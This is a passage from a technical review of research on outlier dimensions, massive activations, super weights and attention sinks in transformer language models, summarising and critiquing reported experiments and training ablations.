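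Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, describe the preference for common words differently. They found a single direction in the final hidden state whose logits approximately reproduce the token frequencies of a large body of text. If λ is the amount of this direction in the hidden state, the model's prediction takes the form

probability of w ∝ frequency(w)^λ · L(w)

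where L(w) depends on the rest of the hidden state. If one word is 100 times as common as another, the frequency term favours it 100-fold at λ = 1, tenfold at λ = 0.5 and not at all at λ = 0.

In Llama models, λ fell quickly over the first tokens of a Wikipedia passage and then levelled off. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and rose sharply again when they switched to a different article partway through. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ became negative, which favours rare words.

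A λ that depends on context is compatible with a constant term, because λ depends on the whole hidden state. The outlier dimensions could add a fixed amount to λ while the other channels subtract more as the context becomes informative. Measuring how much of λ comes from the outlier dimensions would test this explanation. Macocco and colleagues also used passages of exactly 100 words, so they couldn't have seen a change over the first few tokens.

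### Domain-specific channels

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, propose that channels with extreme values specialize in subjects such as biology or mathematics. They give each channel j a score for a subject:

score(j) = average over layers and questions of | mean over tokens of h(t, j) |

They computed the scores from 50 questions in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and selected the 100 channels with the highest scores. To check the selection, they set each channel to zero in turn and measured how much accuracy fell. On average, the selected channels included 89% of the ten channels whose removal reduced accuracy most. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the most important channel for each subject cut average accuracy from 73% to 22%.

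The score finds important channels with little compute, but it doesn't compare subjects, so a channel that is large for every text gets a high score in both biology and mathematics. A massive activation can also produce a high score, because a value of 2,000 at one token in a 200-token question contributes 10 to the average.

Roh and colleagues then used the selected channels to adapt the small model Gemma-2-2B to each subject. They took the model's average hidden state on questions it got right, subtracted the average on questions it got wrong, and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden state while the model answered new questions. Changing only the selected channels raised accuracy by 3.09 points on average, compared with 1.51 points for changing all channels. Changing only the selected channels did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18.

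The advantage is small, since each subject had only 50 test questions, which makes one question worth 2 points. Roh and colleagues also report the best result over all the settings they tried, which makes both gains look larger than they would on new questions. They compared the selected channels only with all channels, so another small set might have worked just as well.

### Information about the input

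Qiu and colleagues observed that the same channels are large whatever the text in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They suggest that these outlier dimensions therefore pass on no features specific to the input, and argue that they serve to rescale the other channels during normalization.

A channel with a large average can still carry information about the input, because whether it can distinguish one input from another depends on how much it varies. A channel that moves between 48 and 52 looks constant on a plot that starts at zero, but it may vary more than an ordinary channel with a standard deviation of 1.

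The small gains are better evidence for their view, because they let very little of what the channel might represent reach the next block directly. Suppose one of 4,096 channels is at 50 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Normalization multiplies all of them by about 0.8. If the large channel has a gain of 0.004, a change of 2 in it reaches the next block as about 0.006, while a typical activation in another channel arrives at about 0.8.

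In some models, outlier dimensions carry information about the input. The activations of channels 308 and 381 in BERT-base, for example, vary with the frequency of the input token. In Pythia-12B, the activations of many outlier dimensions correlate with the frequency of the token the model predicts. Macocco and colleagues describe these dimensions as a constant term, which captures their main effect on the logits but leaves out some variation with context.

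Rudman and colleagues tested how much task information a single outlier dimension can hold after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, then predicted the answers using only whether the highest-variance channel was above or below a cut-off. In GPT-2, this gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, against 81.9% for the full model. The gap was much larger in BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%).

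This result is weak evidence about the models before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may have caused the channel to encode the answer. Choosing channels by variance also favours those whose values differ between inputs, and misses the nearly constant ones that Qiu and colleagues describe.

The claim that outlier dimensions carry nothing about the input is therefore too broad. It is most plausible for large pre-norm models with very small gains on these channels, but even there the evidence is only that the channels look nearly constant and that little of their signal reaches the next block. A more direct test would be to replace each channel's value with its average over many texts. If the channels carry nothing about the input, the model's predictions should barely change.

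## Massive activations: a few huge values at a few tokens

Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who named massive activations in 2024, set the threshold at a magnitude of 100 and about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. They give these magnitudes for one layer of three models:

| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 0.2 |
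| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 0.3 |

The exact threshold hardly matters in LLaMA2-13B, because the second-largest value is 15 times the third. The fifth-largest value in LLaMA2-7B is borderline, at roughly 800 times the median, and Mingjie Sun and colleagues count only the top four as massive.

### Tokens and channels

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. A text therefore has four massive activations, or two if it has no full stop or newline. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in channels 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. In Mixtral-8x7B, they occur in channels 2070 and 3398 at more tokens, including punctuation and words such as "and" and "of".

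GPT-2 resembles LLaMA2-13B in this respect, while Falcon-40B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B resemble Mixtral. In all these models, the channels are the same for every text.

The values also hardly change from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation by magnitude averaged 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and −1,278 in LLaMA2-13B, with a standard deviation of 15. Replacing massive activations with their averages barely affects either model's performance, but setting them to zero ruins it.

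### Rise, plateau and fall

Massive activations appear suddenly in an early layer, keep nearly the same value through the middle of the network and disappear near the end. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing each block's output with the running sum. One or two early blocks add huge values to a few channels. The blocks after them add 100 to 1,000 times less to those channels, so the sum stays almost constant. One or more late blocks then add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the huge values.

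| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear in layer | Later layers cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

In all six models, massive activations first appear in the output of a feed-forward block. Consistent with this, *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found extreme weights in LLaMA2-7B's feed-forward blocks in layer 2 and the last two layers, but not in the layers between.

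Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, attribute the sudden fall to negative eigenvalues. Suppose a layer adds approximately Ah to the hidden state h, where A is a matrix. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue −1, then Av = −v, so the layer cancels the part of h that lies along v.

### Overlap with outlier dimensions

Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied the definition of outlier dimensions from *LLM.int8()* to 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations.

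The definition makes this result likely. A channel must reach a magnitude of 6 at 6% of tokens, or about 246 tokens in a text of this length, whereas LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only two tokens. A massive channel would meet the definition only if it also reached 6 at many other tokens. The result shows that the massive channels in these two models don't, but it doesn't rule out an overlap in other models.

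Qiu and colleagues found such an overlap when they compared four more recent models:

| Model | Attention sink at the first token | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | Yes, in channels 1423 and 1806 | Yes, including channel 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weak | No, the largest activation is 38.5 | Yes, including channel 1572 |
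| GPT-OSS | No | No | Yes |

Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS have outlier dimensions but no massive activations. Both use modified attention, with a learned gate in Qwen3-Next's attention blocks and a learned sink that is not a real token in GPT-OSS. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that the modified attention prevents massive activations.

LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, is a more extreme case. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that channel 3848 of this model is large at every position, with values up to five times those of the next-largest outlier. Removing this channel makes the model repeat the same tokens endlessly, whereas removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B only slightly lowers that model's accuracy on a small set of maths problems.

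### How a feed-forward block makes a massive activation

Shangwen Sun and colleagues work out the mechanism for Llama 2 7B. The feed-forward block receives a normalized vector x of length √d, where d is the number of channels. Each entry i of the longer vector inside the block, called a neuron, has two sets of input weights, g(i) and u(i). The block takes the dot product of x with each, passes the first through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the two results. A down-projection matrix D then combines the neurons into the output for each channel k:

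y(k) = sum over neurons i of D(k, i) · SiLU(g(i)·x) · (u(i)·x)

SiLU(z) equals z / (1 + exp(−z)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero, so SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03.

The first step is to replace SiLU(z) with z. In Llama 2 7B this is a fair approximation at tokens with massive activations, where SiLU changes neither the direction nor the length of the vector of gate values g(i)·x by much. Each output is then a sum of products of two entries of x, which makes it a quadratic form:

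y(k) ≈ xᵀ S(k) x, where S(k) = ½ · sum over i of D(k, i) · (g(i)u(i)ᵀ + u(i)g(i)ᵀ)

Massive activations affect so few channels because the matrix S(k), which depends only on the weights, has far larger entries for those channels than for the others. This difference appears only in the blocks that create or cancel massive activations.

In those channels, one eigenvalue λ(k) of S(k) is also much larger than all the others. If s is the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1, the output depends almost entirely on how well x lines up with s:

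y(k) ≈ λ(k) · (s·x)² = λ(k) · d · cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between s and x. The second expression follows because x has length √d, so s·x is √d · cos θ. The last line of the paper's derivation has √d · cos θ instead of its square, which appears to be a misprint.

Because the cosine is squared, the block responds much more strongly to vectors aligned with s. With 4,096 channels, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s, so d · cos²θ is about 1. At a cosine of 0.5, it is 1,024. If λ(k) were 2.5, a first token with a cosine of 0.5 would receive about 2,560 in channel k, while a typical token would receive about 2.5.

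A single neuron can explain why one eigenvalue dominates. The matrix that neuron i contributes to S(k) has at most two nonzero eigenvalues:

½ · D(k, i) · (g(i)·u(i) ± ‖g(i)‖ · ‖u(i)‖)

If g(i) and u(i) point the same way, the two terms in the bracket are equal, so the eigenvalue with the minus sign is zero. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that g(i) and u(i) are nearly parallel for the neurons with exceptionally large weights in D.

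They also found that the affected channels share nearly the same eigenvector s. One would expect this if a single neuron, or a few similar ones, contributed most of the output in these channels, because the matrices S(k) would then differ mainly by the factor D(k, i). The channels would become massive together, with their values in a fixed ratio.

The four largest values in LLaMA2-7B fit this prediction. The first is 1.69 times the second, and the third is 1.68 times the fourth. Two tokens with different cosines would produce this pattern, since cos²θ scales both channels equally.

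### Why the first token triggers the block

The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention head returns that token's value vector. The attention block therefore multiplies the token's normalized vector by the same fixed matrix, whatever the rest of the text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that this matrix turns the token's vector towards s.

Their main evidence is a test of every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens produced massive activations when placed first in a text, but rarely when placed later. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose lookup vectors had barely changed during training.

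A fixed matrix explains why the later text doesn't matter, but not why nearly all tokens end up close to s, since a matrix can send different inputs in different directions. For tokens to end up there, the early layers must also push most first tokens in a common direction. The vocabulary test shows that they do, but it doesn't show how training caused this.

Full stops and newlines reach s in much the same way as the first token. Their lookup vectors are largest in the channels where the normalization gain is also large, so these vectors are unusually long after normalization. Many early attention heads then put most of their weight on the token itself, as they do at the first token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to.

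Wang and colleagues find that the first token and later tokens become large through different computational paths. This is compatible with Shangwen Sun and colleagues' account if the paths differ in the attention blocks and meet in the same feed-forward block. Wang and colleagues also approximate the responsible part of the network with a matrix, and find that a token grows when it aligns with the direction that the matrix stretches most. That direction plays the same role as s, although a linear approximation can't reproduce the squaring.

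The hidden states of tokens with massive activations point in different directions before the feed-forward block and in nearly the same direction after it (cosine similarities are close to 1). Before the block, they therefore need to share only a component along s, which the block amplifies until it is much larger than the rest of the hidden state.

### From the normalization to a single weight

Other researchers have traced massive activations to different parts of the same block. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B always appear in layer 7, for texts from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long. They call this layer the "massive emergence layer". The normalization before its feed-forward block enlarges the first token far more than the others, because the first token's largest values are in channels with high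 gain.

Shi and colleagues then removed each component in turn. Removing the normalization made the massive activations much smaller, but they lasted through the network. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded later. The feed-forward block is therefore the main source, although other blocks can partly replace it. These results fit the quadratic account, in which the matrices S(k) include the normalization gains.

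Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger to one channel of the normalized input. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens and examined the feed-forward block of layer 2. In one example, only the first token developed massive activations. Channel 894 had the value 8.8 at that token, where no other channel reached a magnitude of 2, and was between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four tokens.

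They also gave the block random, heavy-tailed vectors. The output contained massive activations when they moved the largest entry into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742.

To see why one channel can do this, suppose channel c has a large positive value a and the other channels stay fixed. The dot products for neuron i then approach a times the neuron's weights for that channel, g(i, c) and u(i, c). SiLU keeps the positive gate values and removes the negative ones, so the output in channel k is approximately

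y(k) ≈ a² · sum over neurons i with g(i, c) > 0 of g(i, c) · u(i, c) · D(k, i)

Neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the neurons' contributions to channel 894, measured by squared size. Nearly all of the neuron's output goes to the channels with massive activations. Squaring turns a ratio of 8.8 to 1 into about 77 to 1.

Mao and colleagues describe the channel as controlling massive activations, but one of their experiments suggests this description is too strong. They replaced the first token's value in channel 894 and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The token's share of attention stayed near 89% for all values from −2.5 upwards, including zero, and dropped to about 46% only at −7.5 and below.

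Removing the channel's contribution was therefore not enough to weaken the attention sink. The other channels may have kept the gate of neuron 1417 open until a strongly negative value closed it. A large value in the gating channel can trigger the block but may not be necessary to trigger it.

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) ranks the neurons in the relevant layer by how strongly they respond to a beginning-of-text token, a special token that many models expect at the start of every input. It calls the input weights of the top-ranked neurons "massive weights".

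Setting these weights to zero for the top five neurons of Llama-3-8B reduced its average accuracy on five tasks from 73.0% to 39.4%. Disabling the thousands of other neurons in the block instead reduced it only to 71.0%. In Llama-3-70B, keeping only the top five reduced accuracy much more, from 80.1% to 59.4%.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, trace massive activations to single entries of the down-projection matrix D. They find these entries by running one prompt and looking for a layer where both the input and the output of D spike. The input spike identifies the neuron and the output spike identifies the channel, which together locate the weight. They then remove that weight and repeat the search until the large activations are gone. Most models they examined had no more than three of these "super weights", and none had more than six.

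Setting the super weight of the original Llama-7B to zero reduced the model's massive activation by 75% and its average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%. Setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero lowered accuracy by less than one point. Removing the super weight also shifted the model's predictions towards common words and punctuation, making "the" about twice as likely and a comma about ten times as likely.

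Losing the massive activation accounts for only part of this damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but put the massive activation back, accuracy rose to 50.1%, recovering about two-fifths of the loss. The weight feeds the same channel at every token, so removing it also changes that channel's value at tokens without massive activations.

*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) also finds that the super weight only partly explains the outlying activations. After the matrix containing LLaMA2-7B's super weight was compressed, restoring that weight was necessary but not sufficient to recover these activations.

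### One mechanism or several

The strongest evidence that these accounts describe one mechanism is that they independently arrive at the same coordinates:

| Model | Massive channels | Super weight (Yu and colleagues) | Two strongest neurons (Oh and colleagues) | Neurons driven by the gating channel (Mao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | From neuron 7890 to channel 2533 | 7890, 10411 | 10411, 7890 |
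| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | From neuron 7678 to channel 4743 | 7678, 8811 | Not studied |
| Llama-3-8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | Not studied | 2427, 198 | 2427, 198, in a related DeepSeek model |

They also agree on the layer in LLaMA2-7B, after adjusting for Yu et al. and Mao et al. counting layers from zero. A large value in channel 310, the model's gating channel, drives neurons 7890 and 10411, and the down-projection weights carry their output to channels 1415 and 2533. The gating channel, the massive weights and the super weight are successive parts of this path.

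It is still unclear whether the gating channel is the whole trigger. If it is, the direction s should point almost entirely along channel 310. If s is spread over many channels, then channel 310 is only its largest component, which would also explain why setting LLaMA-3.2-1B's gating channel to zero left the attention sink in place. This would be easy to check, since both the direction and the gating channel can be found from published weights.

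Mao and colleagues think their results conflict with the quadratic account, because replacing SiLU(z) with z works poorly in most of the models they tested. At the first token, the cosine similarity between the gate values before and after SiLU was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B and 0.92 in the DeepSeek model, but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

This comparison covers all the neurons in the block, although only a few produce the massive activations. A gate value of 20 passes through SiLU unchanged even if SiLU removes thousands of small negative values elsewhere. The approximation can therefore hold for these few neurons even if it fails for the vector as a whole. Mao and colleagues' formula also grows with the square of the input, so the disagreement is more about the derivation than the mechanism.

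The quadratic approximation gives the same output for x and −x, but in the actual block, SiLU brings the gate close to zero for one of them. The gating channel therefore has a fixed sign in each model, positive in LLaMA2-7B and negative in QwQ-32B.

Published findings differ on where massive activations start in some models. Shi and colleagues place the emergence layer of Qwen3-8B at layer 7, as do Shangwen Sun and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, whereas Oh and colleagues found it at layer 2 in both versions of Llama-3-8B. Mao and colleagues also found it at layer 2 in the DeepSeek model, which is built on a Llama model of the same size. Shi and colleagues track the total length of the first token's vector. In Llama 3.1, this length keeps growing after the emergence layer, so they may have picked out a later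 increase.

### How far the pattern generalizes

The 2026 studies find the same sudden rise in an early layer of every standard model they examine, including seven in Shangwen Sun and colleagues, ten in Shi and colleagues, and six in Mao and colleagues. Most of these models belong to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which have very similar architectures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of more varied models.

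Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, tested a more varied set of 18 models. When the input started with a beginning-of-text token, all of them except OLMo-2-7B had massive activations. The quadratic mechanism can't explain the massive activations in GPT-2, OPT-6.7B, Phi-2 and two Falcon models, because their feed-forward blocks don't multiply two dot products together. In Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, the values also build up gradually over many layers instead of appearing in one.

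The beginning-of-text token matters more in some models than in others. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have no massive activations without it. Mingjie Sun and colleagues list the first token among the affected tokens in Mistral-7B. But Oh and colleagues found that when the text began with an ordinary word, this model's massive activations appeared at the first full stop instead. With the beginning-of-text token at the start, the massive activations moved to that token.

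In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the special token has massive activations even in the middle of a text. In Llama 2, it has them only at the start, where nearly any other token would too. Massive activations therefore depend mainly on position in some models and on a particular token in others.

Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models also lack the plateau, and their largest activations tend to keep growing with depth. Owen and colleagues suggest this is because these models normalize each block's output as well as its input. In Gemma-3 the values exceed about 65,000, the largest number the common 16-bit format float16 can hold.

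Owen and colleagues also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models. Massive activations are therefore not limited to tokens that carry little meaning, such as a full stop or "of".

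## What massive activations do and whether a model needs them

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested how important massive activations are by overwriting them. They ran each model up to the layer where these values first appear, overwrote them there, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, this meant changing at most four numbers per text.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
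|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so neither model did better than chance once its massive activations were set to zero. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not hurt their performance.

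### A constant that later layers rely on

Mingjie Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, which are numbers a network adds regardless of the input, like b in y = Wx + b. They replaced the massive activations with their means over 100 other texts, so the new values contained no information about the text the model was reading. The predictions barely changed, which suggests that later layers use the constant value but not the small variation around it.

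The positions of the massive activations could still carry information, because replacing a value with its mean leaves it at the same token. This could matter in LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations can appear at the first full stop or newline, whose position depends on the text, but not in LLaMA2-13B, where they appear only at the first token.

Setting massive activations to zero removes a constant and also enlarges the other channels, because normalization divides the hidden state by its length. The two massive activations at LLaMA2-7B's first token average 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the vector a length of about 2,970. If the other channels have a root mean square of 0.5, their combined length is only 32. Zeroing the two large values would therefore make the other channels about 90 times larger in the next block's input. The damage could come from this amplification as well as from the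 missing constant.

Owen and colleagues repeated the test on more models, with a beginning-of-text token at the start of each input. Replacing massive activations with their means was nearly harmless everywhere, but the effect of zeroing them varied enormously:

| Model | WikiText perplexity, unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
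| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would perform worse when their massive activations were set to zero. Zeroing tended to do more harm in models like LLaMA-2-7B, where the activations rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly across the layers. It did little harm in Falcon-2-11B, where they grow in several steps through the middle layers.

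That pattern suggests a limitation of the test, because Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only once, where they first appeared. If later blocks keep adding to the same channels, the massive activations can grow back. So although zeroing the values did no harm in OPT-6.7B and Falcon-2-11B, this doesn't show that either model could work without massive activations at any layer. Zeroing them after every block would test this.

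Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations also help a model resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input chosen to cause errors. They view a network as dividing its input space into regions and applying a different linear map in each. A very large activation moves the hidden state away from the boundaries between regions, so an attack is less likely to push it across one. Zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia-160M reduced the share of predictions that survived such an attack from 6.6% to 1.0%, while zeroing six random ones reduced it only to 6.1%.

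However, zeroing the largest activations also cut the model's accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, and a damaged model may be easier to disturb for many reasons. Massive activations also occur at very few tokens in a language model, so they could protect the other tokens only through attention. Comparing models trained with and without massive activations would be a better test.

### From a massive activation to an attention sink

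At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, RMSNorm scales the two massive activations to 55.1 and −32.5 and the other channels to near zero, before the learned gain is applied.

The two large values keep a fixed ratio, so the normalized vector is nearly the same at every token with massive activations. Shi and colleagues also find that the direction of these hidden states stays stable in later layers, which limits what attention can do with them.

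A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized vector by a weight matrix. With only two channels of any size, the key is approximately

key ≈ 55.1 · k(1415) − 32.5 · k(2533)

where k(j) contains the head's key weights for channel j, including the gain. These weights are fixed after training, so the token has almost the same key in every text. The head's queries can then learn to match that key.

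Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, from layer 3 onwards, most attention scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while scores for the tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. A modest difference in scores is enough to create an attention sink. If 100 ordinary tokens each score −5 and the sink token scores 1, the sink token gets 80% of the weight after softmax.

Not every head develops a sink. Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared a head that had a sink with one that didn't, and found that queries lay closer to the sink token's key than to other keys only in the head with the sink. They used a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, but their training experiments also support the idea that sinks depend on how well a head can separate the sink token's key from the others. A larger head dimension gives it more room to do this. When they split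 the same total capacity into 512 heads of dimension 8, 11% of the heads had a sink, compared with 46% for 32 heads of dimension 128.

### Sinks as a volume control

If the sink token receives a share p of a head's attention, the head's output is

output = p · v(sink) + (1 − p) · (weighted average of the other tokens' values)

An and colleagues found that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so the first term adds little. The second term shrinks as p grows. At p = 0.5, the other tokens contribute half of what they would without a sink, and at p = 0.9, a tenth. A head can therefore reduce its output by attending more to the sink.

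Mingjie Sun and colleagues emphasize the first term. They found that the sink tokens' contribution was nearly identical at every position in a text, as if the model were adding a bias to the attention output. An and colleagues instead emphasize the factor 1 − p, since the sink's share ranged from about 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. To find out which role matters, they trained five small GPT-2 models with different attention formulas:

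| Change to attention | New way to scale down the other tokens' contribution? | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| A learned vector added to the output | No | Yes |
| A learned vector added in an amount that depends on the context | No | Yes |
| An extra learned key and value inside the softmax | Yes | No |
| Output multiplied by a factor computed from the input | Yes | No |

Supplying a way to scale the output prevented outliers, but supplying a bias did not, even when the size of the bias depended on the context. The extra key and value inside the softmax add a bias, but they also take weight away from the real tokens.

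This result is compatible with massive activations being constant. The sink token's key can stay the same in every text while the queries change, so each head can still adjust p to the context. Replacing the massive activations with their means preserves this mechanism.

The learned sink in GPT-OSS is an extra number b that each head has in the denominator of its softmax:

weight(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / (exp(b) + sum over all u ≤ t of exp(score(t, u)))

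The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one. If b is 3 and four tokens all have a score of 0, together they receive 17% of the weight. If one token's score rises to 5, the total rises to 88%. The head can output little until a relevant token appears, without using the first token as a sink. Qiu and colleagues use this to explain why GPT-OSS has no massive activations.

A learned sink, which is an extra learned key and value in every attention head, doesn't always remove massive activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues used one to eliminate them in GPT-2 with no loss in performance. Owen and colleagues reproduced the reduction in GPT-2, but their model did worse on a test of common-sense reasoning. The same change failed in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where the largest activation was 1,512 with the extra key and value and 1,416 without them. Attention went to the extra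 key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the beginning-of-text token.

### The argument that models need massive activations

These findings suggest an argument that transformers need massive activations:

1. Softmax makes every head distribute all of its weight, even when no token is relevant.
2. Heads therefore need a token that can take the surplus weight without adding much to the output.
3. To attract weight in any text, this token needs a key that hardly depends on the text.
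4. A token can have such a key only if massive activations dominate its hidden state.

The first premise is true by definition for standard softmax attention. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the second mathematically, for tasks in which the correct output depends on a trigger token. To solve these tasks accurately, a one-layer softmax model must form a sink at every position without the trigger, and a deeper model must form one at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the same tasks without sinks.

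The theorem covers a particular family of tasks, but language models plausibly face similar situations. An and colleagues note that some tokens, such as delimiters, need little information from the context. Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which sinks kept the tokens' hidden states from mixing too much.

The third premise is plausible because a changing key would be harder for the queries to match. The fourth is the weakest, since a model might produce a stable key in some other way. The zeroing experiments can't rule this out because they only show what a model depends on when its weights developed around massive activations. Finding out whether another model could work without massive activations requires training one.

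### Training models without massive activations

Shangwen Sun and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time in Llama-style models with seven billion parameters. They measured attention sinks with a "sink ratio", the share of heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
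|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Gated attention, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gates that ignore the input, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
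| Training loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, before the block's output joins the running sum. In a model with 4,096 channels, the normalized output has a length of 64 before the learned gain, so a single block can no longer add thousands to one channel. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, but almost as many heads had attention sinks.

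The sinks survived when the largest activation shrank by 86%, which is strong evidence against the fourth premise. An activation of 520 may still count as massive, depending on the median, which Shangwen Sun and colleagues don't report. The second sandwich design avoids this problem because its largest activation is 92, below the threshold of 100. In that design, 42% of heads still had sinks.

Normalizing block outputs doesn't guarantee small activations, as Gemma-3 shows, because the learned gain on the second normalization can make a block's output large again.

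Gated attention is another way to remove the need for a sink. It multiplies the attention output by a gate computed from the token's current hidden state, so the model can reduce a head's output directly. With gating, the sinks and the largest activations mostly disappeared, with no meaningful change in perplexity.

The gates worked only when they could respond to the context. Gates that were the same for every input left the sink ratio at about 42%. Gates based only on a token's position left it at 41%, and gates based only on its identity left it at 31%. This agrees with An and colleagues' finding that models use sinks to adjust attention to the context. Sharing one gate across all the heads at a token also left the ratio at 31%, presumably because different heads need different settings.

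Massive activations can also grow while sinks become rarer. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues counted the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose tenfold and the sink ratio fell to 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when predicting from a short context. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and the model's predictions at those positions had never counted towards the loss. Its heads might form more sinks in longer texts.

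These runs are good evidence that language models don't need massive activations. Several designs matched the standard model's perplexity even though their largest activations were far smaller. Shangwen Sun and colleagues don't report how much perplexity varies between repeated runs, so the differences of 0.1 may be noise, but a serious loss of performance would have been visible.

### Rescaling through normalization

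Qiu and colleagues argue that models use outliers to control, through RMSNorm, how strongly the other channels reach the next block. They call this "outlier-driven rescaling" and say it applies to both massive activations and outlier dimensions. In their view, attention sinks cause the same kind of rescaling through softmax.

The idea was tested by training two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. Some runs clipped the hidden state, replacing any value above a threshold with the threshold.

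| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, clipped at 100 | Training diverged | Training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and learned scales before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and gates after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |
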